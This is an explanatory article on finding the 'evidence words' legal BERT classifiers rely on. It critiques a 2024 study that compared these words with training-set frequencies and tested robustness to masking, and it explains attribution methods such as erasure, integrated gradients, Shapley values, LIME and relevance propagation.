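# Finding the words a legal language model uses as evidence and comparing them with its training data

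## Legal text classifiers, their training data and the idea of evidence words

A legal text classifier is a program that assigns one or more labels to a legal document or part of one, such as the human-rights articles a state violated or the topic of a contract clause. For several years researchers have mostly built these classifiers from BERT, a language model Google published in 2018, and its close relatives. Such a model has about 110 million adjustable numbers (parameters), and nobody can tell by looking at them why a document got its label. One way to look for the reason is to score each word in the document by its effect on the prediction. The highest-scoring words are the evidence words. In 2024 Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective*, did this for a legal version of BERT. They found mostly punctuation and function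 words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of") and interpreted these as the model's decision rules. Judging that interpretation requires some knowledge of how the classifier works and what its developers trained it on.

### From a statement of facts to a score per label

A classifier given the statement of facts in a case before the European Court of Human Rights first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries. Common words have their own entries, and rare words are split into pieces. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (Belew, 2025) gives an example in which the surname Gaskill becomes "gas" and "kill", with a prefix on the second piece to show that it continues a word. A list of evidence words therefore starts as a list of tokens, including word endings separated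 from the rest of the word.

The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of 768 numbers learned in training, and adds numbers that encode the token's position. Twelve attention layers follow. Each computes three new vectors from every token's current vector, a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices Q, K and V, with d the length of a key, they combine as

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

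The dot product of token i's query and token j's key measures how much i draws on j. Dividing by √d keeps these products in a workable range, and the softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. Token i's new vector is the weighted average of all the tokens' values. After one layer, the vector at "detention" may already contain something about "unlawful" three words earlier. After twelve layers, the vector at any position, even a comma, can contain information from the whole passage.

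The input starts with a special marker, whose final vector serves as a summary of the text. A last layer turns this vector into one raw score z per label. If several labels can apply at once, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps each raw score separately to a score between 0 and 1, so z = 1.2 gives 0.77 and z = −3 gives 0.05. The classifier then predicts every label whose score passes a threshold, often 0.5. If exactly one label applies, a softmax converts the raw scores into scores that sum to 1, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest score.

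BERT and its first legal versions accept at most 512 tokens, but statements of facts are long. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, counted a median of 984 words and a maximum of 35,416 in 9,000 Strasbourg training cases. About 80% of the cases exceed the limit, so they kept the first 256 and the last 256 tokens of each and dropped the middle. Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2021), in *LexGLUE*, a widely used collection of seven legal datasets, instead encoded up to 64 paragraphs of 128 tokens each and merged the paragraph summaries with a small second transformer. This scored about ten points higher than plain truncation on the task of predicting violations. Truncation also limits the later search for evidence words, because it cannot find words that were removed.

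### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers train such a classifier in two rounds, pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, they hide some of the tokens in a huge unlabelled collection of text and adjust the model's parameters so that it predicts them. The original BERT learned this way from Wikipedia and a corpus of books. Legal-BERT, the model in the 2024 study, has BERT's size and design, but its developers pretrained it on 12 gigabytes of legislation, contracts and court cases, and built its vocabulary from legal text. In fine-tuning, researchers add the last layer described above and continue training on a much smaller set of labelled documents to adapt the parameters to the legal task.

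Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) also used the name Legal-BERT, in *When Does Pretraining Help?*, for their own models, which were pretrained on 3.4 million US decisions. To avoid confusion, Chalkidis and colleagues gave the name CaseLaw-BERT to the version with a legal vocabulary.

The two rounds of training use very different amounts of text. El Kacemi and colleagues report a mean of 1,619 words per training case, so the 9,000 Strasbourg cases hold about 14.6 million words. That is about 90 megabytes at six bytes a word, less than a hundredth of Legal-BERT's pretraining text. Anyone comparing evidence words with "the training data" has to specify which set they mean. The two sets also share some of the same kind of text, because Legal-BERT's pretraining collection already contained judgments of the Strasbourg court.

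### The tasks

Five tasks recur in this literature. The dataset sizes below come from LexGLUE, except those for the overruling sentences, which come from Belew.

| Task | Input | Output | Training / development / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR Task A | statement of facts | articles the court found violated | 9,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| ECtHR Task B | statement of facts | articles alleged to be violated | 9,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
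| LEDGAR | contract clause | one of 100 topics | 60,000 / 10,000 / 10,000 |
| Overruling | one sentence | overrules an earlier case, or not | 2,000 / none / 400 |
| CaseHOLD | passage citing a case | the right holding out of five | 45,000 / 3,900 / 3,900 |

Tasks A and B share their cases. Both keep ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, and a case can have several of them as labels, or none. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, compare Task B to topic classification: facts about government surveillance point to the right to private life whoever wins. Task A is harder in principle, as the model must identify the article and also predict that the court found a violation. In practice the two can come close together, because for some articles an allegation in this dataset very often ends in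 a violation. (Court staff draft the fact sections and finish them only after the decision, which causes trouble of its own.)

Task A's labels are badly unbalanced. El Kacemi and colleagues count 4,704 training cases (52.3%) labelled with Article 6, the right to a fair trial, and 41 (0.5%) labelled with Article 9, on freedom of thought and religion. A further 914 have no violation. The proportions also change over time. Chalkidis and colleagues split the cases by date, with training cases from 2001 to 2016 and test cases from 2017 to 2019, and Article 6 appears in only 299 of the 1,000 test cases. A classifier that has learned to expect Article 6 in half of all cases will overpredict it on the test set.

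Each LEDGAR clause has a single topic and comes from a contract filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For the overruling sentences, attorneys at the legal research company Casetext chose the positive examples, and the company drew the negative ones at random from case law. Zheng and colleagues consider this the easiest of their three tasks, since judges who overrule tend to use words like "overrule" and "disapprove". A lawyer can therefore list the expected evidence words in advance, which makes the task useful for testing methods that find them.

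CaseHOLD tests whether a model can identify a holding, the rule that an earlier decision stands for. The model reads a passage that cites a case with its holding blanked out, then chooses the holding from five candidates. Zheng and colleagues built the set from US decisions and took the four wrong answers from holdings with similar wording, so that a model could not find the right one from shared vocabulary alone. A law student got 94% right on a pilot version.

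### Micro-F1 and macro-F1

Plain accuracy misleads when labels are this unbalanced, so researchers report F1 scores. For one label, let TP be the number of cases where the classifier rightly predicts it, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Then

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

which runs from 0 to 1, though papers often multiply it by 100. Micro-F1 adds up the three counts over all labels before applying the formula. Macro-F1 applies it to each label and averages the results, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

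An invented example uses only two labels from Task A's test set. On Article 6, the classifier finds 240 of the 299 cases and raises 60 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.80. It misses all five Article 9 cases, for an F1 of 0. Its micro-F1 is 240 / (240 + ½(60 + 64)) = 0.79, and its macro-F1 is 0.40. In Task A, the F1 formula ignores cases where the true answer and the prediction are both "no violation", so LexGLUE's scoring treats "no violation" as an eleventh label.

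In tests by Chalkidis and colleagues, Legal-BERT reached a micro-F1 of 70.0 and a macro-F1 of 64.0 on Task A, 80.4 and 74.7 on Task B, and 88.2 and 83.0 on LEDGAR. A linear classifier that only weighs how often words and short phrases occur scored 87.0 and 81.4 on LEDGAR, within two points of Legal-BERT. It scored 62.6 and 48.9 on Task A, and 22.4 on CaseHOLD, which is barely better than guessing. How well single words predict the answer varies greatly between tasks, so a list of evidence words should be more informative for LEDGAR than for CaseHOLD.

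### Which models people use in 2026

Most published work on evidence words concerns models of BERT's size. The strongest language models today are generative, which means they write text in reply to an instruction, and they are thousands of times larger. Thomson Reuters, for example, built a legal model from an open one with 397 billion parameters. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) compared it with nine other large models, and all ten scored between 67.8 and 74.2 on legal classification.

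BERT-type models are still the most widely used language-processing models, according to download statistics cited by Stammbach and Henderson (2026) in *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*. Stammbach and Henderson also trained new legal versions that read 8,192 tokens at once. One reason to use these models is confidentiality. A public defender who sends client data to a commercial service may lose legal privilege over it, whereas a small model runs in-house. Researchers test both kinds of model side by side on new datasets such as *HKJudge* (2026), a corpus of annotated judgments.

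Comparisons between fine-tuned classifiers and generative models are hard to interpret. *LegalBench-BR* (Carvalho Neto, 2026) reports 87.6% accuracy for a fine-tuned Portuguese BERT at sorting Brazilian cases into five areas of law, against 65.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 60.0% for GPT-4o mini. But those generative models were small, already old and given no examples, the test had only 105 cases, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had produced most of the labels. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) has a result that appears to favour generative models, with 88.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model on a simplified, two-way version of Task A, but it warns against comparing this figure with Legal-BERT's 64.0. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on forecasting 22 free-speech rulings from the facts. The model got 77% to 82% right depending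 on the instructions, while always answering "violation" would get 77%.

Lawyers and researchers use models like Legal-BERT as well as large generative models for classification. Findings about Legal-BERT's evidence words therefore describe a kind of model that is still in use, but they may not apply to the generative models.

### Why common words fill any list

A few words make up much of any text. Under Zipf's law, a rule of thumb named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, the word at rank r in the frequency table occurs about 1/r times as often as the word at rank 1. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the top word accounts for 9% of all running text, the top ten for 27% and the top hundred for 48%. The word at rank 1,000 occurs 92 times in a million. Real English is a little flatter at the top, with "the" nearer 6%. Legal text follows the same pattern. Most of the 50 most frequent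 tokens that Belew's four models share in the CaseHOLD training data are words like "the", "of" and "that", but a few are legal words such as "holding", "court" and "defendant".

A random draw of 50 words from a 1,000-word statement of facts will include about 13 occurrences of the ten most common words in the language, based on Zipf's figures, and will probably miss a word like "detention". Across a thousand cases, this procedure uses no model and still picks "the" more often than any other word.

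### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of evidence words often conflate three statements that are worth distinguishing. In the Legal-BERT study, Chen and colleagues write of "the decision rules (evidence words) of models", as if decision rules and evidence words were the same thing.

The claim that certain words rank highest is a claim about scores. To support it, a researcher needs a score for every token and a cutoff fixed beforehand, such as the top 5% of each document. It also helps to repeat the ranking with a different scoring method and with a model retrained from another random start, because a list that changes under either is weak evidence about the task.

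Showing that the evidence words' frequencies resemble those in the training data requires two sets of word counts and a measure of how alike they are. It also requires the same measure for words drawn at random from the same documents, because Zipf's law alone makes the two sets look alike.

Counting words cannot establish that the model decides by the listed words, because that claim is about what would happen if the text were different. To test it, the researcher has to change or remove those words and see whether the prediction changes, then do the same to an equal number of other words from the same document. A decision rule should also hold for cases the model has not seen.

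An invented case shows how much the statements can differ. In a 1,000-token statement of facts, masking "detention" lowers the score for Article 5, the right to liberty, by 0.40. The next 49 tokens in the ranking are commas and function words, and masking any one of them lowers the score by 0.002. The frequencies of the top fifty tokens look much like those of ordinary text, because the commas and function words outnumber "detention" 49 to 1. Yet if the effects simply add up, those 49 tokens together lower the score by about 0.10, a quarter of the drop from masking "detention" alone.

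## The 2024 study that matched evidence words to training-set frequencies

In a study published in March 2024 in the proceedings of AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, Haotian Chen, Lingwei Zhang, Yiran Liu and Yang Yu interpreted Legal-BERT's evidence words as its decision rules. They suspected that legal classifiers predict outcomes from accidental features of the text instead of legally relevant facts. An earlier preprint of the work, *Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), explains the theory at greater length and gives results to more decimal places. The two versions mostly agree but differ on how often small changes to the text alter Legal-BERT's predictions.

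### From masked tokens to two sets of counts

Chen and colleagues scored words by erasure. They replaced one token at a time with BERT's mask marker, ran the classifier again and took the drop in the true label's score:

F_y(dᵢ) = o_y(D) − o_y(D′)

Here D is the statement of facts, D′ is the same text with token dᵢ masked, and o_y is the classifier's score for the true label y. If masking "detention" lowers the score for Article 5 from 0.81 to 0.78, "detention" gets a value of 0.03. If masking a token raises the score, its value is negative. The formula handles one label at a time, and the paper gives no rule for cases with several true labels or none, although Task A has both.

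They kept the highest-scoring 5% of words in each Task A test document, which is about 49 words for a case of 984 words, the median length in the training set. They then pooled these evidence words across all the test documents and counted how often each one occurred. Long documents weigh more in this count because a 5,000-word case supplies 250 words, about five times as many as the median case. They also counted how often each word occurred in the Task A training set and plotted both sets of counts on one chart.

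### Which words came out on top

The most frequent evidence words for Task A are "the", the full stop, "of" and the comma. The next most frequent are the marker for text outside the model's vocabulary, "to", "and", "in", "on" and "had". The chart also includes a few words with more content, such as "court", "child" and an abbreviation that presumably stands for "applicant".

The first two entries in the corresponding chart for Task B are markers that the software adds to the start and end of every input, not words from the document. BERT uses the start marker's vector as the summary of the text, so a high score for that marker reflects how BERT works and has no bearing on the law.

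Chen and colleagues observe in the Task A counts that a few words dominate the training set, that a few words likewise dominate the evidence words, and that the two sets of counts follow "a common distribution". They conclude that, without intervention, a model will "faithfully learn the bias distribution in the training data".

The counts support the first half of this, since most of Legal-BERT's top-ranked tokens, by this scoring method, are common ones. The claim that the model learned this pattern from the training set is much less well supported, because the authors compared the curves by eye, without a measure of similarity or a chance level. They also plotted the evidence words of ordinary BERT and the word counts of a pretraining corpus, but did not discuss either.

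### Predicting from 5% of the words

In a further test, Chen and colleagues deleted everything except the evidence words and ran Legal-BERT on what remained. Its F1 score fell from 72.4 to 66.7, which is 92.13% of the original score. (The 72.4 is probably a micro-F1, since the paper's main results list a micro-F1 of 72.3 for Legal-BERT.) They infer that many predictions rely on less than 5% of the words.

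The selected words evidently carry a lot of information about the label, although the true label helped to select them, which may have inflated the result. The test also doesn't show which words the result depends on. The chart that compares evidence words with training data also includes "school", "explosion", "search", "detention" and "tax". As with "detention" in the invented case earlier, a few such words could account for most of the 66.7.

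The authors also give two examples of individual predictions that changed. In the first, the facts contain the phrase "the first applicant" in square brackets. Legal-BERT predicts no violation from the full text, but with the opening bracket masked, it predicts violations of Articles 1, 5, 9, 10, 11 and 14. ("Article 1" is presumably Article 1 of Protocol No. 1, which protects property. The preprint lists only the other five articles for this example.) In the second example, which appears in the preprint, masking one "the" adds Article 5 to a prediction that had named only Article 3, the ban on torture and inhuman treatment.

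These examples show that a change with no legal meaning can alter a prediction. They don't show how often this happens, or how close the original scores were to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a label whose score moves from 0.499 to 0.501 counts as a new violation. A shift that small could easily explain the second example. It is a less plausible explanation for the first, where six labels changed at once, but we can't check because the authors report only the labels and not the scores.

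### The causal account

Chen and colleagues explain these results with a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one variable directly influences another. C stands for causal information, the facts that decide the case under the law. N stands for non-causal information, such as grammar, writing habits or a person's gender, and Y stands for the judgment. In the preprint, they add T, the text of the case. C influences Y, and both C and N influence T. N should not influence Y, but it can correlate with C, partly because grammar constrains how people describe facts.

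A classifier receives only T, in which C and N are mixed together, and learns how likely each Y is given T. In the preprint's example of the resulting risk, if the men in a sample of robbery cases happened to cause more serious damage than the women, a model could learn to predict heavier penalties from gender. The authors call this data imbalance and treat the high frequency of function words as another instance of it.

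They then list 25 combinations of relations between C, N and Y that a model might learn. Eleven of these can reduce the training error to zero, and only one of the eleven uses C alone. Because training involves randomness, chance partly determines which one a model learns.

Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal a bad result, because researchers usually assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. Suppose a drafting habit puts a certain phrase into 80% of the cases with a violation and 20% of the others. A classifier that only looks for this phrase is right 80% of the time, both on the training cases and on test cases from the same court with the same habit. Its accuracy looks the same as that of a model that reached 80% by weighing the facts, until the habit changes.

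This argument is sound, and it is a good reason not to treat a high F1 score as proof of legal reasoning. But Task A only partly fits the assumption, because its test cases are more recent than its training cases. A shortcut tied to one period would therefore lower the model's test accuracy somewhat, but test accuracy would still not reveal a shortcut based on a drafting convention that the court kept throughout.

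The account has a more serious gap for function words. In the robbery example, gender goes together with the penalty, but a full stop appears in every statement of facts, whoever won. If "the" makes up 6% of the words both in cases with a violation and in cases without one, its frequency can't help predict the outcome, however common the word is. The authors would need to show that the use of these words differs between outcomes, and their frequency chart doesn't separate cases by outcome.

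Learning from T is also not a fault in itself. If the text states every relevant fact, the best possible prediction from the text is the same as the best possible prediction from C.

### Eight attacks on the text

Because ordinary test data can't expose a lasting shortcut, Chen and colleagues altered the test data. With advice from legal experts, they designed eight small changes, which they call attacks. The experts thought some of these would never change the judgment and the rest usually wouldn't. For each attack, the researchers measured the share of predictions that stayed the same, whether right or wrong. The table instead gives the percentage of Legal-BERT's predictions that changed, as reported in the preprint.

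| Change to the text | Task A | Task B | LEDGAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask a function word | 0.22 | 0.31 | 5.19 |
| Mask any word | 0.34 | 0.47 | 11.27 |
| Remove the number before the text | 0.21 | 0.33 | – |
| Remove the dot after that number | 0.17 | 0.19 | – |
| Mask a punctuation mark | 0.18 | 0.36 | 3.24 |
| Mask an auxiliary verb | 0.26 | 0.35 | 1.52 |
| Mask an article | 0.21 | 0.23 | 1.56 |
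| Mask a preposition | 0.22 | 0.32 | 5.12 |

The figures in the 2024 version are rounded but nearly the same. The largest difference is for auxiliary verbs on LEDGAR, where it implies 3.2% instead of 1.52%.

When Chen and colleagues masked a function word, 99.8% of Legal-BERT's predictions on Task A stayed the same, as did 94.8% on LEDGAR. The Task A figure is hard to reconcile with their conclusion in the 2024 version that Legal-BERT "exhibits poor robustness", especially on LEDGAR. They also write that changes in irrelevant information make it alter at most 11.27% of its predictions, but that figure comes from masking any word in LEDGAR clauses, including relevant ones. They acknowledge this a few paragraphs later, noting that even a person would struggle to classify a clause about agriculture if "vegetables", "fruits" or "agriculture" were hidden. The LEDGAR figures for irrelevant information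 are 5.19% for function words and 3.24% for punctuation. These are not negligible, but they are less than half as large, and they come from a contract task whose evidence words the study does not chart.

The preprint has a bigger discrepancy. Chen and colleagues write that changing irrelevant information leads Legal-BERT to alter "at least 14.40%" of its judgments, but every Legal-BERT figure in the preprint's table is lower, and the highest for Task A is 0.34%.

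Another version of the experiment, also in the preprint, produced much larger numbers. The authors picked 9,367 LEDGAR inputs and 28,180 Strasbourg inputs on which they expected Legal-BERT to be vulnerable to a change in a single function word. The model changed its prediction on 58.10% of the LEDGAR inputs and 11.12% of the Strasbourg ones. Because the inputs were chosen for their expected vulnerability, these percentages are weak evidence of how the model behaves on ordinary inputs.

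Liang, Ma and Zhu (2026) cite the finding without such qualifications. In *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction*, they write that the 2024 study demonstrated that minor changes to punctuation "can significantly alter predictions". In that study, masking a punctuation mark changed 0.18% of Legal-BERT's predictions on Task A.

The table also allows a comparison that the paper doesn't make. On all three tasks, masking words of any kind changed more predictions than masking function words alone. The first group includes function words, so the effect of content words must be larger still. If half the words in that group were function words, masking a content word changed the prediction about 0.46% of the time on Task A, twice the rate for function words, and about 17% of the time on LEDGAR, more than three times the rate. The model therefore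 seems to depend more on a content word than on a function word, on average. A list of evidence words could still be full of "the" and "of", because these words occur so much more often.

One of those words, "of", may carry more meaning than the authors' interpretation allows. It is near the top of the list that they describe as words with hardly any meaning, yet they excluded it from their preposition attack because it can indicate ownership.

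### The case for the authors' reading

The low percentages for Task A are weaker evidence of robustness than they look. Masking one token in a 984-word statement of facts removes about a thousandth of the text, which nearly any classifier should withstand. A model could depend heavily on function words as a group and still be unaffected by the loss of one. The attacks therefore can't rule out that Legal-BERT uses function words collectively, for instance by picking up on a writing style.

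The percentages may count masked words rather than cases. Task A has 1,000 test cases, so with one masked input per case, 0.22% would be an impossible 2.2 cases. Chen and colleagues must have masked several words per case or averaged over several runs. The other experiment's 28,180 Strasbourg inputs suggest that they masked several words per case, because those inputs came from a set of only 1,000 cases. If 0.22% is a rate per masked word, a case with 300 function words has 300 chances to change. If the changes were independent and evenly spread, about 48% of such cases would contain at least one function word whose masking alters the prediction (1 − 0.9978³⁰⁰). The true share is probably a good deal lower, since the changes should cluster in cases whose scores are already close to the threshold, but it could still be far above 0.22%. This share is arguably more relevant to a litigant than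 the rate per word, and Chen and colleagues themselves hold the classifier to the standard of a judge, who should never change a ruling because of a missing bracket.

Other models in the same table did worse than Legal-BERT. Longformer, a transformer built for long documents, changed 8.54% of its Task A predictions when the authors masked a function word, about 39 times Legal-BERT's rate. The worry about irrelevant words is therefore better founded for some other legal classifiers than for Legal-BERT, whose evidence words are central to the authors' argument.

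Another reason to take the worry seriously is that staff at the Strasbourg court finish writing the facts only after the decision, so the wording can reflect the outcome. Santosh and colleagues found clear examples in an older dataset, used to predict whether the court had found any violation. About 2,600 of its 7,000 training cases were complaints that the court had rejected as inadmissible, usually on formal grounds, and the dataset labelled these "no violation". Almost all of them open with the same formulaic sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer, which the other cases lack. Their paragraph numbers are also lower, because no separate section on procedure comes before the facts, so these numbers could help a model predict the label.

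Task A contains only admissible cases, so it doesn't have this shortcut, and removing the number before the text changed just 0.21% of Legal-BERT's predictions. Subtler drafting habits may still provide shortcuts. If court staff describe events differently once they know the state has lost, the difference could well show up in tenses, auxiliary verbs and connecting words spread over many paragraphs, so masking a single token would not reveal it.

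## Scoring each word's effect on a prediction

Chen and colleagues masked one token at a time, so a token scores zero if masking it doesn't change the prediction. An important word can therefore score zero when the text makes the same point twice. Other methods of feature attribution (giving each input token a score for its effect on one prediction) treat such words differently. The choice of method can affect whether "detained" or "the" ranks first in a list of evidence words.

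A toy classifier makes the difference easy to see. Suppose its score for Article 5 is

f = min(1, a + b) + 0.01c

where a, b and c stand for the words "detained", "custody" and "the", and equal 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't. Either of the first two words is enough to lift the score by 1, and having both adds nothing more. "The" adds 0.01. With all three words present, f is 1.01.

### Erasure

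Erasure, the method used in the 2024 study, is also called leave-one-out. A 512-token document needs 513 runs, one for the full text and one for each token left out. In the toy example, "detained" and "custody" both score 0 because each makes up for the loss of the other. "The" scores 0.01 and ranks first.

Erasure makes the opposite mistake with words that only work together, counting their shared effect more than once. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a score x₁ · x₂ · x₃ with the values 2, 3 and 4. Setting any one of them to zero takes the score from 24 to 0, so each gets an effect of 24. The three effects add up to 72, so erasure scores can't be read as shares of the prediction.

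There are several ways to "remove" a token. Chen and colleagues replaced it with BERT's mask marker, and You and colleagues stopped the other tokens from attending to it. Deleting it shifts every later token by one position. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the position but treats its content as unknown, and compares the probability of the output with and without knowledge of the token. Most of these methods produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, which can distort the scores.

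A researcher can handle redundancy by removing words in groups. Removing "detained" and "custody" together lowers the toy score by 1. But a 512-token document has 130,816 pairs of tokens, so the researcher needs some idea of which words to group.

### Gradients

The gradient of the score with respect to a token's embedding shows how fast the score would change if each of the embedding's 768 numbers changed a little. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains the network, computes the gradients for all tokens in one backward pass, at about twice the cost of a forward pass. The length of the gradient shows how sensitive the score is to the token, but not in which direction. Gradient × input keeps the sign, by taking the dot product of the gradient with the embedding eᵢ:

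GIᵢ = (∂f/∂eᵢ) · eᵢ

This estimates the effect of erasure and takes little compute. If the score were a linear function of the embeddings, replacing eᵢ with a null embedding e₀ would lower it by exactly (∂f/∂eᵢ) · (eᵢ − e₀). *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to get a score for each token from a reward model, which grades other models' output, because running the reward model once per token would take too long. When e₀ is all zeros, the formula is gradient × input.

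The estimate fails where the score has levelled off. In the toy example, a + b is 2, which is on the flat part of min(1, a + b), so the gradients are 0, 0 and 0.01, the same as the erasure scores. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses essentially this function to argue against plain gradients. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 2, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the input gets no credit. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik and Bastian, 2026) adds second derivatives and a masking term for generative models. Second derivatives can pick up interactions between words, but they are also zero where the score is flat.

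Gradients are also noisy in deep networks. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) attributes the poor results of gradient × input on large transformers to this noise.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat stretch by collecting gradients on the way up to it. They start from a reference input x′, an "empty" version of the text, and move in a straight line to the real input x:

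IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Software approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced values of α, then adds up the results for a token's 768 dimensions to get the token's score. The scores of all tokens sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

In the toy example, with an all-zero reference input, a, b and c all equal α along the path. The gradient for "detained" is 1 until α reaches 0.5, where a + b reaches 1, and 0 after that. Its average is 0.5, so "detained" gets a score of 0.5. "Custody" also gets 0.5, and "the" gets 0.01. The three scores sum to 1.01, as completeness requires.

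Completeness also provides a check on the number of steps. With five steps, the toy scores are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.01, a fifth short of the correct total. With 25 steps, they are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.01, which is 4% short. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

The method also assumes that the gradient exists along the path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that this can fail in networks with ReLU or max functions, which have kinks. The toy path crosses a kink at a single point, which doesn't affect the scores. If the network computed max(a, b) instead, which gives the same result when a and b are 0 or 1, the whole path would run along a kink and the scores would depend on how the software handles ties. BERT mostly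 uses smooth functions, so this is a minor concern for legal classifiers.

The choice of reference input matters more. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings. They concede that no real text looks like this, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes zero a natural limit for "no information". In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared zeros, the mask marker, the padding marker and the average of all embeddings, using a relative of BERT that rates how goal-directed a text sounds. They chose zeros and 300 steps, partly because the model's output for the all-zero input was usually closest to zero. Every reference input kept the text's start and end markers, so those markers score exactly zero, whereas under erasure they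 scored highest in Chen and colleagues' chart for Task B.

Aghababaei and colleagues also had a problem with negation. In a sentence containing "are not lazy", most of the score went to "not", although the meaning depends on the whole phrase. They therefore grouped words that belong together grammatically and added up their scores. The same problem could easily occur with "was not informed of the reasons for his arrest". In a list of single words, "not" would then look like a meaningless function word, even though it makes the facts a potential violation.

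### Shapley values, SHAP and LIME

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to text, the method starts with an empty document, adds the words one by one in random order and records how much the score rises with each. A word's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

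Here S runs over all sets of words that don't include word i, and n is the number of words. In the toy example, "detained" adds 1 if it comes before "custody" and 0 if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so "detained" and "custody" both get 0.5. The word "the" always adds 0.01, so it gets 0.01.

The result is the same as for integrated gradients, and the two methods are closely related. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Shapley values as averaging over sets of features and integrated gradients as averaging over a continuous path. But the methods can give different answers. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, which determines the minimum, while Shapley values split the credit evenly between x₁ and x₂. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat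 subjective".

Exact Shapley values for 512 tokens would require the score of every subset, and there are about 10¹⁵⁴ subsets. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate the values with less computation. One approach is to sample orders in which to add the tokens, which takes 512 runs per order. Most of these runs use texts with large gaps, on which a classifier may behave oddly. GradientSHAP uses gradients instead. In Aghababaei and colleagues' tests on very short posts, it took 0.05 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 for integrated gradients, but it was worse at picking out words that changed the prediction.

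LIME makes many copies of the text with random words removed, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which words are present. Each word's coefficient in the linear model is its score. LIME works with any kind of classifier because it uses only the classifier's outputs.

How LIME treats repeated words depends on how many words it removes. If each word in the toy example stays with probability p, the coefficient for "detained" is 1 − p, the chance that "custody" is missing and so "detained" makes a difference. Removing half the words gives 0.5, as with Shapley values. Removing one word in ten gives 0.1, and removing one in a hundred gives 0.01, the same as for "the". LIME normally gives extra weight to copies that resemble the original, which has much the same effect as removing fewer words. Sundararajan and colleagues note more generally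 that LIME may sample only the flat part of the function.

### Repetition in legal facts

Statements of facts are very repetitive. A case about detention may report that the police arrested the applicant, that a judge remanded him in custody, that he was in detention for eight months and that the authorities prolonged it four times. If one or two of these passages are enough for the classifier to give Article 5 a high score, masking a word in any one of them hardly changes that score. The repeated legal words then score as low as the more numerous commas and function words.

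The 2024 study's method has this weakness, so its list could look the way it does even if Legal-BERT relied heavily on legal vocabulary, as long as the documents repeated that vocabulary often enough. The study doesn't settle whether this happened. The toy function exaggerates the problem, because a real score rarely becomes completely flat, and "detention" and "tax" did make it into the chart. Masking every occurrence of "detained", "detention", "custody" and "remand" at once would test for the problem with fairly little compute. If the score falls by much more than the sum of the separate effects, erasure has been undercounting these words.

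Integrated gradients and Shapley values reduce the problem but don't remove it. If any one of n mentions is enough for the prediction, these methods give each mention a score of 1/n. With 20 mentions, each scores 0.05, but with more than 100, each would rank below "the", which scores 0.01. Adding up the scores of all occurrences of a word helps, but it also adds up the roughly sixty occurrences of "the" in a 1,000-word document. The ranking therefore still depends on whether the researcher scores occurrences separately or adds them up.

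### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the score at the output and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time, so that the shares in every layer add up to the same total. In a linear layer, unit i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε) ] · Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the amount that i contributed to unit j in the next layer, Rⱼ is the share that j has already received, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to j, they get three quarters and one quarter of its share.

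Some parts of a transformer don't fit this rule, especially the softmax, the normalisation layers and the product of attention weights and values. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) introduced a version now called CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants and sends everything back through the values. Achtibat and colleagues' AttnLRP sends half to the values and half to the weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. Both methods pass shares through the normalisation layers unchanged, because a standard linear approximation there would lose about 99% of the total.

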